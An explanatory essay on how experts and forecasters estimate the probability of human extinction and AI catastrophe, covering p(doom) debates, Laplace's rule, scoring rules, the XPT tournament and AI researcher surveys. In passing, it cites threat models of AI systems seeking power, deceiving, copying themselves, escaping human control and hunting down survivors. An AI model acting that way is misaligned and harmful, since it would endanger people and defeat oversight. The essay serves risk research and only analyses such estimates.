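# Estimating the probability of unprecedented catastrophes when forecasters' values affect their answers

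## What does it mean to give a probability for something that has never happened?

An estimate of catastrophic risk is a probability that someone assigns to a disaster on a scale humanity has never experienced, such as its own extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, but no such records exist for human extinction. Governments and the public therefore rely on the judgment of domain experts (specialists in a hazard such as AI, nuclear weapons or pathogens) and experienced forecasters. Many of these people care a great deal about the outcome, and many belong to communities whose members share their worries. This makes it hard to know what their estimates mean and how much each one reflects evidence rather than the forecaster's values.

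### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 this became a public dispute. In a post on X, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied on September 8 that Coxon was right and that the danger of AI ending the human race was real. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% over the following ten years, in a post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and, as GDN Online reported, did not explain how later systems might cause human extinction.

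For years, AI researchers have exchanged estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Some people use the term to mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

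Critics objected that Hubinger's figure was a guess. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with rain forecasts, which rest on physics and long records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data. (Shendruk also restated "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts Hubinger's period by more than half.) The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that outsiders who hear 10% from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, when the field has no record of predicting anything of the kind. Gold wanted researchers to go on warning people, but without figures. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks doom very likely, dislikes p(doom). He says, in remarks collected in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, that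 an overall guess belongs at the very end of an inquiry into the underlying factual questions.

### Degrees of belief

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which states how confident a person is given their evidence. He had not measured anything and did not claim to have. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes such a probability as a feature of the believer's state of mind rather than of the world. The theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another.

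The usual argument for consistency, set out in the blogger fabricatidiem's *Cooking the Dutch Books*, is that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability should be willing to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann gives a 30% chance to a war next year and an 80% chance to no war. Ann should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if war comes, and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 but together always pay $1. Consistency would prevent that ten-cent loss, but it doesn't determine how likely war is, since 30% and 70% are consistent, and so are 1% and 99%. Likewise, one person can put extinction from AI at 0.01% and another at 90% without either breaking a law of probability, so any reason to prefer one estimate must come from something other than consistency.

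### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters usually look first for a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases they accept as comparable form the reference class. An insurer might start with all drivers in one city, then narrow the class by age or type of car.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the fullest statement of the critics' case, starts from this choice of comparison cases, which is always a matter of judgment. The judgment does little harm for car accidents, where estimates might differ by 20% from one dataset to another. It matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made "superforecasters" known (generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions), observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a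 failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused does not help either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably yield a tiny probability, but one that applies to today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

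Theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike end a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often an impact of a given energy occurs. Physics and some data from nuclear tests give an estimate of how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this calculation because it concerns a purely physical system. They see no comparable calculation for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and they conclude that the published probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses. They add that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, which a guess does not provide.

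### What an uneventful record implies

It is tempting to say that the base rate of human extinction is zero and leave it there. But an event that has not happened yet may still be possible, and Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to turn a run of non-events into a probability. Treat the unknown chance *p* of the event in any one period as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After *n* uneventful periods, weight each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced such a record. The average of the weighted values is the chance of the event in the next period:

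1/(*n* + 2)

With no record, the rule gives a probability of 1/2. Applying the rule to each period in turn gives a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) for at least one event in the next *m* periods. The table applies both formulas to human extinction from any cause within the next ten years, the horizon that Hubinger used.

| Where the count starts | Length of record | Chance, counting in decades | Chance, counting in years |
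|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years | 1/30,002, about 0.003% | 10/300,011, about 0.003% |
| First nuclear weapons | about 80 years | 1/10, or 10% | 10/91, about 11% |
| Release of ChatGPT | about 4 years | 1/2, or 50% | 10/15, about 67% |

Every row has zero extinctions, yet the answers differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Most of the difference comes from when the count starts. Counting in decades instead of years matters only when the record is short, and then the result reflects mostly Laplace's starting assumption and very little evidence. The middle row's 10% matches Hubinger's estimate by coincidence and doesn't support it. The first row is a reasonable starting point for a danger that has always been present, such as supervolcanoes. It is much less informative about a danger that people invented last century or have yet to invent. Choosing a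 row therefore requires assuming how new the danger is, which is the question in dispute.

The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from the past because observers can only find themselves in histories in which their own kind survived. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 50% chance of extinction every century for ten centuries. About one would survive. If its historians applied Laplace's rule to those ten centuries without extinction, they would estimate a 1/12 (roughly 8%) chance of extinction in the next century, although the true chance would still be 50%.

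Survival can still be evidence of safety if both safe and dangerous planets exist. If the example also included 1,000 safe planets, nearly all the surviving historians would live on them, so a historian who knew only that their planet had survived should expect it to be safe. If there is only one world, which might be dangerous or safe, philosophers disagree about whether its inhabitants can infer anything from being alive. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors argue that survivorship may lead humanity to underestimate the rate of natural catastrophes, but that in most plausible cases correcting for it shortens the Earth's estimated habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, which leaves millions of years. They worry more that the climate may be closer to a tipping point than its calm past suggests, and so easier for human activity to upset. Survivorship has much less effect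 on estimates for small disasters because these leave witnesses, which is another reason to trust the asteroid figures.

### The case for stating numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that giving a number makes sense even when past cases settle so little, because people have to express their uncertainty somehow and words do it worse. If an expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", that could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act quite differently on each. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported an example from the September quarrel. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Gold had wanted warnings without numbers,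 and this was one, but a reader cannot tell from it whether Christiano was more or less worried than Hubinger.

Alexander uses coins to answer the objection that giving a probability means pretending to know something you don't. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you know to be biased in an unknown direction, and for some unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labeled heads and tails. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

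Calibration can also give people a reason to trust probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Each event can be unique, because the test covers many different questions. Alexander cites studies in which people who often use probabilities are well calibrated, and in which even the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% is informative. This is a good answer to the objection that a one-off event cannot have a probability. It is a weaker answer for extinction, because no list of resolved questions includes one. Nobody would start preparing if, as Narayanan and Kapoor imagine, a forecaster with a good record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

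People can also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

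Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or politics. They disagree about what a lightly held probability can justify, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not restrict AI development on the basis of one. An essay in Lawfare responds that uncertainty about a potentially catastrophic technology is a reason for precaution. It appeals to maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied without probabilities, maximin would also have governments arm against the aliens. The essay avoids this by adding that most AI experts see a substantial risk, so its argument still depends on the experts' judgments of likelihood.

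### Belief, stakes and persuasion

Someone who gives a probability of 10% may be reporting how likely they think an outcome is, but the figure may also reflect how bad they think it would be or what they want listeners to do. In a cost-benefit calculation, likelihood and badness are separate quantities that the analyst multiplies. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of the world's population. This holds even if extinction is unlikely, so a person can consistently believe the chance is 1%, think the outcome would be monstrous, and want drastic action.

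People do not always keep the quantities separate. A motivated belief is one that a person's wishes or values have influenced, and that influence can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Gowers admits putting off thinking about the subject, partly for fear that a high estimate, say 30% within five years, would bring unwanted moral duties.

A strategic report is a stated probability that differs from the speaker's actual belief because of the effect the speaker wants it to have. Some skeptics suspected one in September, when Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused the industry of "doom trolling". Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the fear was real and not a marketing scheme. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, quotes both and thinks there is some truth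 in the accusation. The figure alone can't show whether a report is strategic, because a sincere 10% and a tactical 10% look the same. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists small talk, attention and reputation among the things people want from predictions, and retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said it would come three days before the king's, which gave the king a reason to spare him.

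### Scoring rules

For ordinary forecasts there is a standard defense against strategic reports. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting their actual belief. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

- Brier, or quadratic: penalty = (*q* − *x*)², where lower is better.
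- Logarithmic: score = ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not, where higher is better.

For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p*, the expected Brier penalty of reporting *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only the first term of the second line, which reaches its minimum of zero when *q* = *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10%, and 0.13 for reporting 30% to alarm people.

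Many people have a range of probabilities in mind for extinction, rather than a single *p*. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, both rules then favor reporting the mean of the range, though the median may be closer to what most of us would call the person's true belief. Under these rules, a forecaster torn evenly between 0.1% and 20% should report about 10%, which matches neither estimate.

A scoring rule can be applied only once the outcome is known, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive the reward. Even when the outcome is known, the rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly but doesn't correct for how they formed them. If dread has already raised a forecaster's belief from 2% to 10%, they will still expect the best score from reporting 10%.

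## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given for extreme outcomes?

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to ask a large group of people to estimate existential risks. The best-known estimates at the time were those of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. His book *The Precipice* included a table of personal estimates, among them a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over roughly a century. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask many experts about all the main risks at once. They therefore set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022.

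### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with FRI, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two numbers must have been swapped, so the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The superforecasters had earned that label in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where they forecast foreign elections, protests, the price of gold and similar questions. The experts were volunteers. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements, according to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some fields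 had few experts, with about 30 people answering as experts on AI and only about ten on nuclear war. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, met only a fraction of the other participants but noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning.

Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. Next the organizers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with one another. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Participants also explained their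 reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The XPT therefore offered participants money for accurate answers to short-range questions and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters, so payment did not depend on the eventual outcome.

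The organizers also spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe alone ran to about three pages. In brief, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

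### The estimates to 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast, meaning the forecast with half the group above it and half below. In the AI rows, "experts" means AI experts only.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
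| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The figures for pathogens are weaker evidence than the others. FRI's funders worried that discussing engineered pandemics might spread dangerous information, so the organizers left those questions out of the tournament and asked them once in a survey afterwards, without the months of debate that preceded the other forecasts.

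Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that they expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 50 for nuclear weapons and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. Alexander's explanation is that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, while an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

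The superforecasters' extinction estimates for the separate causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. The organizers asked about the total separately, and medians across forecasters need not add up the way one person's probabilities should. Participants may also have allowed for dangers that weren't listed. Still, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk depends on whether one uses their answer about the total or the sum of the separate causes.

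Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for human-made hazards. The nuclear experts' median for extinction was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and the ratio for AI was about eight. The two groups nearly agreed about asteroids and other non-human causes, at about 0.004% each. Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher figures for everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly, but he takes the agreement on non-human causes as evidence against that. Alexander found similar agreement on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Forecasters had past data or established models for all these questions, and the groups disagreed more on questions where they had neither.

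In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, over the near future. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001% (one in a million), a ratio of 200 to 1. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, or 37 to 1. The ratio shrank further by 2100, although the gap in percentage points grew. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the ten years to 2036 is about nine times the XPT AI experts' median for 2050. The XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT, however. FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most kept their forecasts.

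One possible reason for the gap is that superforecasters doubted that anyone would build very powerful AI. The organizers tested this in the survey after the tournament by telling participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, which they defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that transforms the world as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, and it rose to 1% under the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A ninefold difference became a sixfold one, so doubts about the technology account for only part of it. (The follow-up question also left "extinction" undefined, so the before and after figures do not match exactly.)

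In other answers, the experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects of advanced AI than about when it would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%.

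The groups differed less in their priorities than in their probabilities, and participants who gave a risk a low probability did not necessarily want it ignored. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was neglected at the margin.

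### Few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of paid argument did not materially change either group's views, although the organizers had hoped it would bring them together. Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, found the results hard to dismiss because they came from experts and proven forecasters with no obvious motive to mislead. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which is still several times what the tournament's medians would support.

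Such stubbornness would be surprising if people weighed each new argument impartially. Karger and colleagues think it less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. These participants may sincerely think the danger lies decades ahead, which would explain the first pattern. The second is harder to explain that way, because they misjudged other people's views, and anyone could have checked those views against the forecasts those people gave.

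FRI also found that estimates were highly correlated across hazards, with participants who gave high probabilities for AI tending to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. There can be good reasons for this. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has reason to worry about all three, and so does someone who expects AI to help people build weapons. Karger suspects that the correlation reflects broad differences like these in how fragile or resilient people think the world is. But a gloomy temperament would produce the same correlation, and so would a commitment to preventing extinction that made every threat to humanity seem more likely. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations. It does mean that an AI expert's high estimate for AI may partly reflect beliefs or feelings that have little to do with AI, and that three high estimates from one person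 are weaker evidence than they appear.

Later events have not settled who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far did not correlate with views on long-term risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT's AI medians come from about 30 experts who spent months on the subject. Surveys reach many more people but take much less of their time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in the fall of 2023 from 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The survey was the third in a series that began in 2016, and it had about four times as many participants as the 2022 round. To keep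 the survey short, the team put most of the questions to random subsets of the participants.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. The survey also included other questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The median was therefore below 10% for one wording and at least 10% for another, so the typical AI researcher's estimate depends on how the question is asked.

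Many of these researchers took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the social and political forces that will shape the technology.

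A different group gave higher answers to a similar question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who were roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Because "more than 10%" leaves out everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number, and "at least 10%" includes them, the true difference between the two groups is probably larger than the percentages suggest.

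In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Support for a slowdown is a view about policy and can't be converted into a probability. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 20% may still oppose stopping because they expect less careful developers to carry on.

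### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to famous colleagues. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from false information to power centralization, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the following five years.

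Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Among the five risks the study listed as most severe, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves. The panel gave competition between developers or states 16.6%. When the experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

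These figures look far more alarming than the XPT's, largely because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic": more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The XPT's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, so an event that only just counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study could kill one eight-hundredth as many people, or nobody. Two experts who both answered 20% may also have had different disasters in mind, one financial and one lethal. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

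It would also be wrong to combine the 24 figures, because the categories overlap and many of the risks would rise or fall together. For example, if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could belong both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks. If we treated eighteen risks of 10% each as independent, we would get an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

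### Which figures can be compared

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts about AI again, using the XPT's definition of catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The table compares these figures with the other main estimates.

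| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT (2022) | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Median 12% |
| XPT (2022) | 88 superforecasters | Same | To 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| XPT (2022) | About 10 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons leave under 5,000 people alive | To 2100 | Median 0.55% |
| XPT follow-up survey | Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens kill over 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Median 0.8% |
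| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | Advanced AI leads to something as bad as extinction | No date | 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Epoch AI | Mostly junior AI professionals | AI better than humans at every task leads to something extremely bad | No date | Three-quarters gave over 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
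| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe, as in the XPT | To 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | Median 10% |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows. Both groups answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline, in the same months, so the difference between 12% and 2.13% must come from the people. Comparing Grace and colleagues' researchers with Epoch AI's forecasters is nearly as useful, because different groups answered similar questions. So is Alexander's comparison of the XPT with Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance to a global catastrophe that Alexander considers very close to the XPT's, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 9%. He suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

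Most other pairs of estimates differ in more than who made them. Hadshar lists a 14% estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith alongside the XPT's figures for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith got 13.5% before rounding by multiplying four probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps: that AI capable of strategic planning becomes feasible by 2070 (65%), that there are strong incentives to build it (80%), that safe versions are much harder to make than attractive but unsafe ones (40%), and that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage (65%). But Carlsmith's example of great damage was a loss of more than a trillion dollars, which could happen without any deaths. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%.

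Ord's estimates run to 2120 and cover existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a permanent collapse that leaves many people alive, so his estimates should be higher than the XPT's extinction figures even if he and the forecasters held identical beliefs. But the broader definition and later end date cannot fully explain the differences. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

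The mean and median of the same answers can also differ widely. Suppose 99 forecasters say 0.01% and one says 20%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.21%, about twenty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The Delphi study's 21.5% is a mean and the XPT's figures are medians, so they would differ even if the same people had answered the same question. Grace and colleagues' 38% to 51% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and a reader who confuses the two will think that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at around 38% to 51%.

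Even specialists can blur these distinctions when they quote one another. Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in the XPT put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the median of 29 AI experts. The median of the 88 superforecasters who answered the same question was 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) newer estimate of 10% for an AI catastrophe has the same outcome and end date as the XPT's 12%, but the difference doesn't show that experts have grown slightly less worried, because the newer estimate is conditional on rapid progress in AI and the XPT's was unconditional. Converting it into an overall estimate would require the experts' estimates for slower progress and their probability of each speed. FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a long-running panel of AI experts, seemed to give a 23% probability of rapid progress.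 Critics pointed out that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. If every panelist were sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the others to misjudge it as rapid, the answer would still be 23%. FRI has since corrected its wording.

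## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

In the XPT, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did, a gap that the two groups' values might explain. Changing a question's wording can make two answers from the same people differ by far more than that, so anyone measuring the effect of values has to allow for wording first.

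### Percentages and odds

The most extreme example comes from a survey published with the XPT, which asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2024 interview that the team then went back to the same people with a list of ten events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than their first answers.

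Karger's team changed the response format and added examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. Earlier research suggests that both matter. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing people comparison risks didn't reduce that effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Karger's team also cut the lowest examples from its list, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been unable to judge such small numbers, or may only have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything listed.

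The answers given as odds are probably too low. Experts and superforecasters agreed in the XPT that asteroids and other non-human causes alone had about a 0.004% chance (1 in 25,000) of causing extinction by 2100, which is 600 times the public's figure for all causes. But the answers given as percentages may overstate what people believed. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that an estimated 66% of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" when a survey offered them verbal options. When another survey asked for a percentage, the median was 15%. If opinion did not change between the surveys, at least 16% of adults must think that a chance of 15% or more is "not at all likely".

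By 2024 Karger's team had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups saw the same wording in the tournament, so wording alone can't explain the difference between them. It could contribute if experts were less used to small numbers. An expert might write 1% for a risk that a superforecaster with the same belief would put at 0.01%. Karger took the two groups' agreement on asteroids as evidence against this, but the experts could have started from published estimates of that risk.

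### Different wordings for AI researchers

Grace and colleagues deliberately varied their questions. Each AI researcher they surveyed answered the five-option question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and a random subset answered each of three more direct questions about extinction.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction (one of five options) | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |
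| AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The last question drew the highest answers, even though extinction through losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the same pair of medians in the previous survey and suggested that the difference might be due to different people getting the two questions. That was a reasonable guess when the groups had 149 and 162 people. In 2023 the groups were much larger and the means still differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is now an unlikely explanation.

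AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this design by arguing that random assignment lets the team check whether views are consistent across wordings. It adds that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance for all time. The medians are fairly consistent. They range from 2% to 10%, even including the 2% median for an "extremely bad" outcome that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found in a separate 2019 survey. That fivefold range is far smaller than the public's, but not much smaller than the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

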